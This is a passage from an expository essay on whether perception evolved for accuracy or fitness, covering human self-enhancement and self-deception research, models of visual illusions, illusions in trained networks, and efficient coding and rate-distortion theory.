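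*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 299 samples and 126,916 people, looked separately at how self-enhancers feel and how others see them. Self-enhancers reported greater well-being, and in studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later well-being. Strangers tended to think well of self-enhancers, but people who had known them longer did not. Those who exaggerated their competence seemed more capable to others but less warm. An inflated self-image may therefore help most in brief encounters, whereas our ancestors presumably spent much of their lives among people who knew them well.

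The health findings also do not hold in every case. Wilson and Lynn cite a nine-year study of more than 1,000 patients with advanced head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than those who were losing hope. David Dunning notes that people who misjudge their own medical competence may ignore their doctor's instructions about high blood pressure.

### When overconfidence wins a contest

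In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler used a mathematical model to show how overrating oneself could raise fitness. Suppose two frogs want the same calling site, which is worth r. If only one claims it, that frog gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger frog wins the site. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

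Each frog knows its own strength but misjudges its rival's by a fixed amount ε, and is as likely to guess too high as too low. It claims the site if

own strength + k > apparent strength of rival

An unbiased frog has a k of zero, and an overconfident frog has a positive k. In a population of unbiased frogs, a slight increase in one frog's confidence changes its behavior in only two situations:

| Situation in which the frog now claims | What the rival does | Average gain from claiming |
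|---|---|---|
| It is stronger by slightly less than ε, but has overrated its rival | Claims half the time | r − c/2 |
| It is weaker by slightly more than ε, but has underrated its rival | Always claims | −c |

The two situations are equally common, because the frogs come from the same population. Slight overconfidence therefore spreads if r − c/2 is greater than c, or

r / c > 3/2

If a fight does 10 units of harm to each frog, overconfidence spreads when the site is worth 20 units but not when it is worth 12. Overconfidence helps a frog by keeping it from giving up contests it would have won, including some it would have won without a fight.

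The threshold depends on the kind of mistakes the frogs make. If they were so evenly matched that each claimed or withdrew at random, an extra claim would bring 3r/4 − c/2 on average, so boldness would spread whenever the site was worth more than two thirds of the cost of a fight.

But the frog does not need a false belief to be bold. Moving k to the other side of the inequality gives

own strength > apparent strength of rival − k

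A frog that judges its own strength accurately but is willing to challenge rivals who seem somewhat stronger makes exactly the same choices as the overconfident frog and has the same fitness. If some sites are worth more than others, the accurate frog could do better by challenging stronger rivals only for valuable sites, whereas a fixed overestimate of its strength would also lead it to fight over poor ones.

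Haselton and Buss, who developed error management theory, reply that a false belief may motivate people better than a policy of acting as if it were true. A man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested in him may overcome his fear of rejection, and his courtship may even win her over. The philosopher Ruth Millikan asks why selection would not have adjusted people's motivation instead. If fear of rejection is too strong, a weaker fear would solve the problem without any false belief. Haselton and Buss therefore need to explain why selection could change the belief more easily than the fear.

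### False beliefs that sustain cooperation

Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated agents that could hold false beliefs about the game they were playing. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. In the friendlier of two environments, an agent's real payoffs were:

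| | Neighbor cooperates | Neighbor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −0.3 |
| Agent defects | 1.3 | 0 |

Each of the 500 agents played against three neighbors. It inherited beliefs about the two payoffs when players chose differently, and learned from experience how often its neighbors cooperated. It then made the choice that seemed best for itself 90% of the time and the opposite choice 10% of the time. In each cycle, 10% of the agents died, and their neighbors competed to fill the empty places with offspring. Success depended on real payoffs.

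A newborn agent assumes that its neighbor is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it knows the real payoffs, it expects 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting, so it defects. If it instead believes that it would get 0.5 by cooperating with a defector and 0.8 by defecting against a cooperator, it expects 0.75 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so it cooperates out of mistaken self-interest.

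In the friendly environment, most agents evolved beliefs under which cooperation was the only sensible choice, and none came to believe that the game was a prisoner's dilemma. In a harsher environment, where the two unequal payoffs were −0.9 and 1.9, most agents correctly believed that the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and they mostly defected.

The arrangement of neighbors explains the difference. Offspring settle beside their parents, so cooperators and defectors each tend to live among their own kind. Earlier mathematical work predicts that cooperation will survive with three neighbors if the recipient gains more than three times what the giver loses. The gain was about 4.3 times the loss in the friendly environment and 2.1 times in the harsh one. An agent in the friendly environment that learned the truth could exploit its neighbors and gain more for a while, but its descendants would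 then be one another's neighbors.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues present their result as support for Hoffman's interface theory of perception, and note that their agents evolved false beliefs even though accurate ones carried no penalty. This support is doubtful, because an interface in Hoffman's sense groups things by their payoffs, and these agents are wrong about the payoffs.

The simulation also gave the agents few ways to cooperate except by mistake, since each one cared only about its own payoff. An agent that knew the real payoffs but also valued its neighbors' welfare could have made the same choices. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that the inherited payoffs could represent emotional biases such as a dislike of inequality, which can lead someone to share food without having any false beliefs.

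In one alternative model, agents knew the real payoffs but could evolve a biased way of learning. A biased agent counted what it would have done in a neighbor's place as extra evidence about its neighbors. This bias also led to cooperation in friendly environments, but less than false beliefs about payoffs did.

### Deceiving ourselves to deceive others

In Johnson and Fowler's model, a competitor's confidence has no effect on its rival's judgment. The biologist Robert Trivers, by contrast, thought self-deception was useful mainly because of its effect on others. In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that where animals deceive one another, selection will favor those that can detect deception. This will in turn favor a degree of self-deception, because an animal can't give away a truth it doesn't know.

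William von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea that self-deception helps people deceive others in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Liars may give themselves away through nervousness, through efforts to hide it, or through the mental effort of keeping two versions of events in mind. People who believe what they say avoid these problems, and others may punish them less severely if the claim turns out to be false.

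But self-deceivers also can't act on the truth. As McKay and Dennett report, critics point out that someone who lies about where food is hidden, and believes the lie, will go to the wrong place. Self-deception can be a net benefit only if the extra success in persuading others outweighs such mistakes. This is more plausible for opinions about one's own worth, where a moderate error may do little harm, than for beliefs about where food is.

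When McKay and Dennett wrote, they knew of no direct evidence for the theory, and the results of one preliminary study went against it. In that study, groups of strangers talked briefly, then each person played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma with every other member of the group. Afterward, each could choose one partner with whom to double the stakes. People who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception were less likely to be chosen. Krebs and Denton reply that the theory concerns the moderate self-flattery that nearly everyone practices, and that extreme self-deception is probably harmful.

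Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele later tested the theory more directly in two experiments with 688 people in all, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone stated privately how well they thought they had done. Those who had been told about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

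To test whether confidence helped, the researchers gave participants partly random feedback. Those who became more confident by luck were more persuasive in the meetings. This is good evidence that confidence persuades, but a confident person whose performance was excellent would presumably persuade just as well. A false belief therefore makes people more persuasive only if their true performance is unimpressive.

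*Strategically Delusional* (Solda and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the main result with a different design. Participants took a test and were then offered a reward either for judging their own performance accurately or for convincing a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, and when they could choose which feedback to see, they searched in ways that made good news more likely. The evidence that the added confidence made them more persuasive was only suggestive.

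Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi then studied experienced debaters in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). International debating competitions assign sides at random, so any average difference in opinion between the two sides must come from the assignment. Debaters' beliefs about relevant facts and their confidence in the position both shifted toward the side they had to defend. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. By Frankish's test, this suggests that the debaters really believed what they said.

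Someone preparing to defend a motion spends the time looking for arguments in its favor, and may be convinced by the ones they find. This could explain the debaters' results without a mechanism that evolved for deceiving others. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argues that positive illusions could be a by-product of our general habits of noticing evidence that fits what we already think and looking harder for flaws in arguments we dislike. People show both habits on subjects such as capital punishment, where their own worth is not in question.

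### From persuasion to offspring

None of these studies shows that a false belief raised anyone's reproductive success. The experiments measured persuasion and money, and the health studies measured months of life. Millikan warns that surviving longer is not the same as being fitter. If relatives have to feed and nurse a dying person, a few more months of life could even leave the family with fewer descendants.

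*The Role of Overconfidence in Romantic Desirability and Competition* (Murphy, von Hippel and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring reproduction. Overconfident people wrote dating profiles that made them seem more confident, which increased their attractiveness, but also arrogant, which reduced it. Other people were less willing to compete with them for a partner. In a simulation that included these effects, overconfidence helped agents find mates when there was competition. However, the study measured success in finding mates only in the simulation, and the profiles could not show whether people who pretended to be confident would have done as well.

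Parents' flattering views of their children have the most obvious connection to reproduction. In the study that McKay and Dennett cite, parents with these views were more satisfied with being parents, but satisfied parents may judge their children more kindly. To show that the views themselves helped parents reproduce successfully, researchers would have to compare equally devoted parents who differed in how accurately they saw their children, and count how many of the children survived and reproduced.

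## Experiments on visual illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that spread outward from its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back along it. An illusion is a percept that disagrees with a measurement. We know the lines are equal because we held a ruler against them and read it by eye. Illusions alone therefore can't show that all perception is false, since we have to trust some percepts to find out that others are wrong.

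Hoffman answers that we read the ruler through our perceptual interface too. But if that is right, illusions do not support the interface theory either. An illusion would show only that two parts of the interface conflict, and a mostly accurate visual system with limited information would produce such conflicts too.

Illusions are evidence about how vision works. When two equal lines appear to differ in length, the visual system must have produced the difference. Vision scientists have explained such errors as best guesses from unclear signals, as responses fitted to natural scenes, and as side effects of the way neurons process signals.

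### A preference for slow motion

A neuron early in the visual system responds to only a small part of the scene. If that part contains a single straight edge, the neuron can detect only the motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in view. The edge could be moving slowly at right angles to itself or faster at a slant. A second edge with a different orientation shows which, since only one velocity fits both edges.

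Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, modeled an observer who uses Bayes' rule to combine such signals. They assumed that the signals are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. For a pattern of moving stripes, their formula reduces to

estimated speed = true speed × c² / (c² + k)

Here c is the contrast between the light and dark stripes, and k is larger when the signals are noisier or the preference for slow motion is stronger. If k is 0.01, the estimate is 96% of the true speed at a contrast of 0.5, but only 50% at a contrast of 0.1. People also see faint patterns as slower than they are, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

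The model also explains a stranger error. When a thin, tilted rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if its contrast is high and diagonally if its contrast is low. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally in both cases. To see why, suppose that the directions at right angles to the edges are 35° and 55° from horizontal for the thin rhombus, and 10° and 80° for the fat one. With one plausible noise level, the model gives these estimates:

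| Rhombus | Contrast | Direction, in degrees from horizontal | Share of true speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | High | 0.5 | 99% |
| Thin | One tenth as high | 23 | 72% |
| Fat | High | 0 | 100% |
| Fat | One tenth as high | 2 | 90% |

The thin rhombus has nearly parallel edges, so when they are faint, many velocities fit both of them almost equally well. The model favors the slower ones, which are diagonal. The edges of the fat rhombus differ so much in orientation that, even when they are faint, few velocities fit both well, and the preference for slower ones has little effect.

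Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate with a cursor which way each one was moving. Their answers shifted gradually toward horizontal as the rhombus became fatter, and the model's estimates closely matched them. The researchers had adjusted one number in the model to get this fit, but making it ten times larger or smaller did not change the overall pattern, and no value could make the model more accurate about thin rhombuses than about fat ones.

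The model fitted other results less well, including exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli later refined the model in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (2005) to account for variation between trials. Weiss and colleagues admitted they had no direct evidence for their assumption about slow motion. Some researchers think these illusions come instead from a link between contrast and speed in natural images.

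If slow motions really are more common, an observer who makes these mistakes has smaller errors on average than one who takes each noisy signal at face value. A visual system optimized only for accuracy would therefore have the same illusions. The illusions also don't seem to be a bias toward caution, because they would make a hard-to-see predator look slower than it is.

### Lengths in natural scenes

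An assumption of this kind helps only if it fits the observer's surroundings. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) describe a 2005 test for the Müller-Lyer illusion by Howe and Purves, who photographed grass, trees and gentle slopes and used a laser scanner to record the distance to every point in each image. Howe and Purves then looked for places where the image matched the figure's lines and fins, and calculated the physical length of whatever produced each match.

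Lines with outward-spreading fins tended to come from longer physical sources than lines with fins that folded back. Photographs that included buildings showed the same bias, and it was no stronger. A visual system that used fins as a clue to physical length would therefore judge length more accurately outdoors than one that ignored them. It would misjudge length in the textbook drawing, where the fins carry no information about length.

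Howe and Purves found a similar match for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. In natural scenes, a circular patch of the image usually comes from a larger object when the patches around it are small.

These measurements show that the clue exists, but not that the visual system uses it. The Müller-Lyer illusion also occurs in touch. In a 1992 experiment by Suzuki and Arashida, blindfolded people traced the figure in raised lines on braille paper. The line that felt shorter had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, close to the 28% the researchers found for vision. Touch does not rely on flat images of distant scenes, so the geometry of those images cannot be the whole explanation for the illusion.

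### Side effects of comparing signals

Many neurons respond more to contrast with the light nearby than to the amount of light, because each cell reduces its neighbors' responses, a process called lateral inhibition. Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell's response is the light from a patch minus half the light from its surroundings. A gray patch with a level of 50 would produce a response of 40 on a dark background of 20, but only 10 on a bright background of 80. People make the same error, seeing a gray patch as lighter on a dark background than on a bright one. On this account, the illusion is a by-product of a comparison that exaggerates edges, which makes objects easier to pick out and can save signaling capacity.

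The illusion could also be the brain's best guess. A patch with dark surroundings may be in shadow, and a surface that reflects that much light from within a shadow is probably pale. Lateral inhibition may be how the brain makes this guess, so we cannot tell from the illusion alone which explanation is right.

Many neurons respond less after long stimulation, so their response to a stimulus also depends on what came before it. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks...*, used this effect to shift where people saw objects. Their 22 participants watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, and again later for 3 seconds at a time. They then saw a picture of a stationary object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its center had been.

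On average, people placed the object 0.20° of visual angle too far left after rightward motion and 0.13° too far right after leftward motion. These errors are about a tenth of a thumb's width at arm's length or less, and there was no reliable vertical shift. The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps to recognize objects. The position they estimated from these neurons' activity shifted in the same direction as in people, although the image had not moved.

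Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes such errors as signs of efficient computation in the brain. That may be true of adaptation in general, but the experiment measured only the errors, not any benefit.

### Does the Müller-Lyer illusion depend on culture?

If people learned to use fins as a clue to length, the strength of the illusion might depend on where they grew up. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. They reported a strong illusion among Americans in Evanston, Illinois, and almost none among the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. They proposed that people who live among carpentered buildings learn to see the fins as corners of rooms and houses. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, psychologists then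 found similar results with other illusions involving straight lines.

Amir and Firestone argue, partly from animal evidence, that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish saw the Müller-Lyer figure, they chose the line that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants, so they had seen little carpentry. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also show the illusion, though one study of dogs did not find it.

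More evidence comes from people who gained their sight late. In 2015 Gandhi and colleagues reported on nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth because of dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye and covered the eye for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, all nine picked the line that people usually see as longer in every version of the figure. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine picking that line in any one version would have been 1 in 512.

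The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues object that the sample was tiny, the measure crude, and the children's earlier vision uncertain. Amir and Firestone reply that although some cataract patients can tell light from dark, this could hardly teach anyone about the corners of buildings. People who have been blind all their lives, including some with no sensitivity to light, also feel the illusion in raised lines. This is strong evidence that the illusion does not require visual experience. However, the children's choices between two lines reveal little about how strong the illusion was for them.

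Amir and Firestone also find problems in the original survey. Segall and his colleagues excluded participants whose answers looked suspect, including those who gave the illusory answer every time. In some groups this removed more than half the participants. With everyone included, the Zulu score would have been closer to the Western scores, even though most Zulu houses in the survey were round. Nearly all the other non-Western groups, including some that showed only a weak illusion, lived in rectangular houses.

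These arguments count heavily against the claim that carpentry produces the illusion, but less against the claim that experience changes what people see. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* disputes Amir and Firestone's broader conclusion. It compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a town and villages in Namibia, and reports large differences in how they see several illusions.

The Coffer illusion is a pattern that contains both rectangles and circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional Namibian villages saw only circles or saw circles first. Both groups saw shapes that are in the pattern, so experience may affect which real structure people notice. It may also affect some errors, because Himba villagers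 judge sizes in the Ebbinghaus illusion more accurately than English people do.

### Illusions in trained networks

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a human perceptual error can arise from training on images alone. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied networks trained to remove noise from images. Some internal units responded differently to two physically identical regions when one would look lighter to people. On suitable images, these responses correlated above 0.70 with a model of human brightness perception and became stronger as the illusion did. The training task mattered more than the network's design. These results support the idea that brightness illusions can come from estimating what is in a noisy image, without any special feature of the brain.

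Motion illusions are harder to reproduce in vision models. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the Rotating Snakes, a still picture whose rings seem to turn. Most detected real rotation correctly, but only one, based partly on human motion pathways, showed some of the illusory rotation. It did so mainly when the researchers shifted the picture slightly to imitate a small eye movement. With a red and green version, it often gave the wrong direction of rotation.

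The networks that Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested did not show the illusion of shifted position either, although they encoded position accurately. When the researchers altered the networks' internal responses as adaptation had altered the monkeys', the shift appeared. So the networks were more accurate than people in this test because they lacked a form of adaptation, not because they had better information about position.

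A network can also give the human answer for the wrong reason. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and showed them to two models that answer questions about images. Some drawings reversed the features that cause the illusion, and others removed them. The models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time when asked about the physical facts, but 71% to 89% of the time when told those facts and asked how the picture looked.

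With extra reasoning switched on, the stronger model usually changed its answer when the drawing was reversed, so it was not just repeating a remembered caption. But when shown a version of the Kanizsa triangle in which people see no triangle, both models still reported one in at least 90% of trials. Watanabe concludes that the results cannot show whether the models have something like a human illusion or have learned how people describe such pictures.

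If a neural network shares a human illusion, the error can arise without natural selection for survival, although the cause may be different in people. A network may not share an illusion because it lacks the relevant assumption, the noise that makes the assumption useful, or the mechanism that produces the error as a side effect.

Neither result shows how often human vision is wrong in daily life. Researchers design illusions to separate clues that normally go together, so they can find out what the visual system assumes. To learn how well an assumption works, they have to sample ordinary surroundings, as Howe and Purves did with their photographs. The link they found between fins and length holds in both fields and towns, so the assumption that misleads us about a drawing could make us more accurate nearly everywhere else.

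## Theory and measurement of limited sensory capacity

In the foraging games, whether accurate perceivers survived or died out often depended on the penalty the modelers set for gathering information. Researchers can try to measure the limits of real senses. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) cites estimates that the light-sensitive cells of the human eye collect more than 5 million bits per second, while people can take in only about 40 to 50. Whatever the exact figures, an animal has to discard most of what reaches its senses, and its percepts can be no more accurate than the distinctions it keeps.

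### Bits and efficient codes

Engineers measure the information in a message by how surprising it is. A message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits. If one pool in eight is salty, learning that a pool is salty provides 3 bits, and learning that it is fresh provides about 0.19. The average is 0.54 bits per pool. If salty and fresh pools were equally common, it would be 1 bit, the most that an answer to a yes-or-no question can provide on average. A percept usually leaves some doubt, so

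information in a percept = average uncertainty before it − average uncertainty after it

Signals often use more capacity than their information requires. Written English has 27 symbols, counting the space, which could carry about 4.8 bits each. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that they carry about 1.4 bits each, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Engineers call the unused capacity redundancy. Natural scenes are also redundant, since neighboring points tend to be similarly bright.

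Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the early stages of the nervous system recode signals to remove redundancy while losing little information, an idea that became known as the efficient coding hypothesis. It implies that a nerve cell with few distinguishable responses should devote most of them to the stimuli it meets most often. Barlow wrote that the primary effect of sensory messages is to change an animal's behavior in ways that help it and its species survive, and he did not think that perception aims at truth for its own sake.

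### A fly's response to contrast

*A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) is the best-known early test of the hypothesis. Laughlin studied cells in the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker a point is than the average around it. A cell that is too sensitive gives its strongest response to many different contrasts, while one that is not sensitive enough hardly ever gives its stronger responses. A cell with four distinguishable responses transmits 2 bits per stimulus if it uses all four equally often, but 1.36 bits if it gives one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

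To use its responses equally, a cell should follow a simple rule:

response = maximum response × share of natural contrasts that are lower than this one

A contrast higher than 80% of those in the fly's surroundings should therefore produce 80% of the maximum response. Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded how the cells responded to sudden changes in a light. The responses closely followed the predicted curve. The curve is steepest at the most common contrasts, so the cell distinguishes those most finely. Because the curve never falls, the responses preserve the order of contrasts, but equal differences in contrast don't always produce equal differences in response.

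Barlow later changed his mind about compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow 2001), he pointed out that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibers, while the first visual area of the cortex has perhaps a billion neurons, so the brain does not seem to be saving capacity there. A tightly compressed code would also make learning harder, because each neuron would respond to many different events and the brain could not easily count how often any one occurred. Barlow concluded that the best code depends heavily on how the brain will use the information. Polania (2019) also describes efficient codes as those most efficient for controlling behavior.

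It therefore matters which mistakes a code should avoid. Suppose a frog's nerve cells can draw many boundaries between salinity levels, and that levels in one range are eight times as common as levels in another. If all mistakes do equal harm, the boundaries should be eight times as dense in the common range. If the harm is proportional to the difference between the two levels the frog confuses, they should be only four times as dense there. The ratio is lower because levels that share a percept are further apart where boundaries are sparse, so confusing them does more harm.

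Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, reanalyzed Laughlin's data. They assumed that flies use contrast to choose flowers and fruit, and that the reward rises in proportion to contrast. Under these assumptions, a code that minimized lost reward fit the cells' responses better than one that minimized the number of mistakes. They call this result anecdotal because they don't know how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness.

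### How many bits a given accuracy needs

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon also founded, brings the harm done by mistakes into the calculation. The "rate" is the information that percepts carry about the world, and the "distortion" is the cost of mistaking one state for another. For any limit D on the average cost, the theory gives the lowest possible rate:

R(D) = the fewest bits per observation that keep the average cost at or below D

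Take a world with two equally common states, fresh and salty, and let every mistake cost 1, so that D is simply the error rate. Then

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

| Error rate allowed | Bits needed per pool |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

A frog that tolerates an 11% error rate needs half as much information as one that is always right. The half bit per pool is an average over many pools. A perfect record of 1,000 pools takes 1,000 binary digits, but one with up to 110 mistakes can take as few as about 500. Reaching this limit requires encoding many pools together, so an animal that has to react to each pool immediately may need more.

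The same amount of information can preserve different distinctions, depending on the cost of each mistake. *The evolution of lossy compression* gives the example of an animal that can safely use one percept for tigers and lions but must not mistake a tiger for a bush. Suppose the three are equally common, and that treating a predator as a bush costs 100 and treating a bush as a predator costs 5. The best encoding with two percepts depends on how much harm comes from treating one predator as the other:

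| Encoding | Average loss if confusing predators costs 1 | Average loss if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger or lion; bush | 0.33 | 6.67 |
| Tiger or bush; lion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Both encodings carry 0.92 bits. The animal should merge lions with tigers if the same escape works against both. If the wrong escape is dangerous, it does better to merge tigers with bushes and flee from both. This second encoding still carries accurate information about where the lions are, although it looks strange as a description of the world.

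### Perception in richer environments

Sarah Marzen and Simon DeDeo show in *The evolution of lossy compression* that whether an animal needs more information when its surroundings contain more kinds of things depends on how much error it can tolerate. They considered environments with N equally common states and drew at random the penalty for mistaking one state for another.

In some of these environments, a fixed share of the confusions is nearly harmless. Suppose that for any state, 1 in 100 of the others would be an acceptable substitute. With 1,000 states, each has about 10 substitutes, and with a million states, each has about 10,000. Either way, the animal needs at most

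log₂ N − log₂(N / 100) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

As the world becomes richer, the number of things an animal can safely treat as the same grows just as fast. In Marzen and DeDeo's simulations, the best encodings needed even less information than this grouping would require.

The result changes if every confusion does at least a certain amount of harm and the animal tries to keep its average loss below that amount. It then has to tell even the most similar states apart much of the time, and the information it needs grows in proportion to log N, where N is the number of states. If it allows an average loss of half that amount, it needs at least 4 bits for 1,024 states and at least 9 bits for about a million.

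Marzen and DeDeo conclude that if the environment becomes richer faster than perception becomes more efficient, selection will leave animals barely able to make the finest distinctions that matter. They call this poised perception. It could explain why some harmless species survive by imitating toxic ones. A predator gains little by telling equally toxic species apart, so a harmless species could be safe if it resembled one of the toxic species about as closely as those species resembled each other.

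This prediction comes from a model in which the harms of perceptual errors have little structure, and it leaves out the resources an animal needs to process the information it has gathered. It also depends on states being discrete. If states lie on a continuous scale such as salinity, with a bell-shaped distribution, and harm grows with the square of the error, then doubling the spread always requires another bit to keep the same accuracy. A frog could ignore many differences between moss species, but it would need more information to perceive salinity as accurately over a wider range.

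### Why percepts can shift away from common values

An efficient code can also produce systematic errors. Bayesian models usually predict that percepts will shift toward whatever is most common, as in the model of motion illusions in which slow speeds are assumed to be more likely. But people's judgments of tilt shift away from vertical and horizontal, the most common edge orientations in natural images, so they see a slightly tilted line as more tilted than it is.

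Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, explain this by combining an efficient code with Bayes' rule. The code divides tilts into steps that each cover an equal share of the lines an animal sees, so the steps are narrow near vertical and wider farther away. Suppose that, because of noise, a signal could have come from any of three neighboring steps, corresponding to tilts of 17°, 20° and 24°. All three are equally likely because each step covers an equal share of lines. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 20.3°. This is farther from vertical than the middle tilt of 20° because the steps widen away from vertical.

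If p(θ) is how common a tilt θ is, and C is a positive constant that depends on the noise in the nervous system, the average error is approximately

bias = C × slope of 1 / p(θ)²

Since 1/p² rises as tilts become rarer, the bias is away from the common ones.

A further prediction distinguishes the model from a general tendency to exaggerate tilt. Noise in the picture, rather than in the nervous system, should blur the possible tilts equally in both directions and make the shift away from vertical and horizontal smaller. Wei and Stocker found that this prediction matched earlier measurements of people's judgments. The model also predicts about 1.5 times as many neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal edges as to diagonal ones, close to the ratio other researchers had found in monkeys and cats. Wei and Stocker (2015) later reported, in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding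 can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, that the model also accounts for biases in how people judge the fineness of stripes.

As with the motion illusions, a visual system could make these errors even if selection had favored nothing except accuracy.

### Training people for accuracy or reward

When accurate information is also useful, it is hard to tell whether human senses favor accuracy or usefulness. Schaffner and colleagues separated the two in two experiments with 86 people in total. Participants saw two small patches of stripes for 0.6 seconds and chose the one closer to diagonal. In the accuracy condition, every correct choice was worth 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one nothing. In the reward condition, the chosen patch was worth between 1 and 46 francs, depending on how diagonal it was, so a mistake between two similar patches cost little.

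The patches came from the same distribution in both conditions. As in natural scenes, nearly vertical or horizontal stripes were the most common, and they appeared about 3.4 times as often as diagonal ones. The researchers summarized each person's code with the formula

precision ∝ k × frequency^q

where k is overall sensitivity and q is how strongly precision depends on how common an orientation is. A code that minimizes lost reward should have a lower q than one that minimizes mistakes, for the same reason that the frog's boundaries should be more evenly spread. People who adopted it would become more precise about diagonal stripes at the expense of the common orientations.

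The participants' choices changed in the predicted direction. During training in the reward condition, accuracy improved more for diagonal patches than for the others, and q fell by 0.29 while k did not change. By the end, q was 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition. A difference of that size would reduce the precision advantage of the most common orientations over diagonal ones by more than a third. By the same calculation as for the frog, a complete switch between the two kinds of code would lower q by about 0.67, so participants seem to have switched only partly.

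The researchers also asked people to rotate a patch until it matched one they had just seen, to test whether the change affected perception or only the choice between patches. No reward depended on how diagonal the patch was. After people trained for reward, their settings became less variable for diagonal patches and slightly more variable for nearly vertical or horizontal ones. In the second experiment, each person trained with patches in only two of four places on the screen, and this pattern appeared only in the trained places. Early visual areas represent each part of the visual field separately, so this suggests that training changed an early stage of processing. However, the statistical evidence for these effects on matching was fairly weak.

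The design also allows a simpler explanation. Diagonal patches were the rarest and also paid the most, so people may just have attended more to the stripes that could earn them the most. Schaffner and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help separate the two explanations, in which both the lowest-paying and the highest-paying stimuli are rare. Their theory predicts that people would then become more sensitive to the lowest-paying stimuli too, which attention to high rewards would not explain.

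Even in the reward condition, participants were more accurate about common orientations than about diagonal ones. Their sensory code still followed the statistics of the scene, adjusted for payoffs. Nothing in the results suggests that participants began to confuse orientations with different payoffs or lost track of the order of orientations from vertical to diagonal.

Schaffner and colleagues trained artificial networks on the same task with a limit on how much visual information could pass through. They took a network trained for accuracy, fixed its visual stage, and retrained only its later stages for reward. This network lost more reward than one trained for reward throughout. Making the later stages larger did not help, because they could not recover information that the visual stage had discarded.

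For payoffs that peak in the middle, like those for the frog's eggs, the best code in their simulation kept the underlying scale and left a later stage to calculate how far each stimulus was from the ideal. The code was less precise around the ideal value than just to either side, because payoffs hardly change near the peak and confusing two nearly ideal pools does almost no harm. An interface strategy would also merge such pools, but this code did not have to merge water that was too fresh with water that was too salty.

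### Paying for attention

In these codes, an animal has a fixed capacity and decides how to divide it. Economists have asked how much information people should take in if they can choose the amount. The economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory called rational inattention, in which people acquire information only as long as it is worth more to them than it costs. In the standard version, they maximize

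expected payoff − price per bit × information acquired

Someone who ignores small price changes may therefore be behaving sensibly, because the money saved by following every change would not be worth the attention required. Michael Woodford, another economist, has applied related ideas to imprecise perception, with a different measure of how demanding information is to process.

The standard version makes exact predictions. Suppose a frog has to judge whether a pool is fresh or salty when both are equally likely, and the stake is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. Its best level of accuracy then satisfies

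odds of being right = 2^(stake / price per bit)

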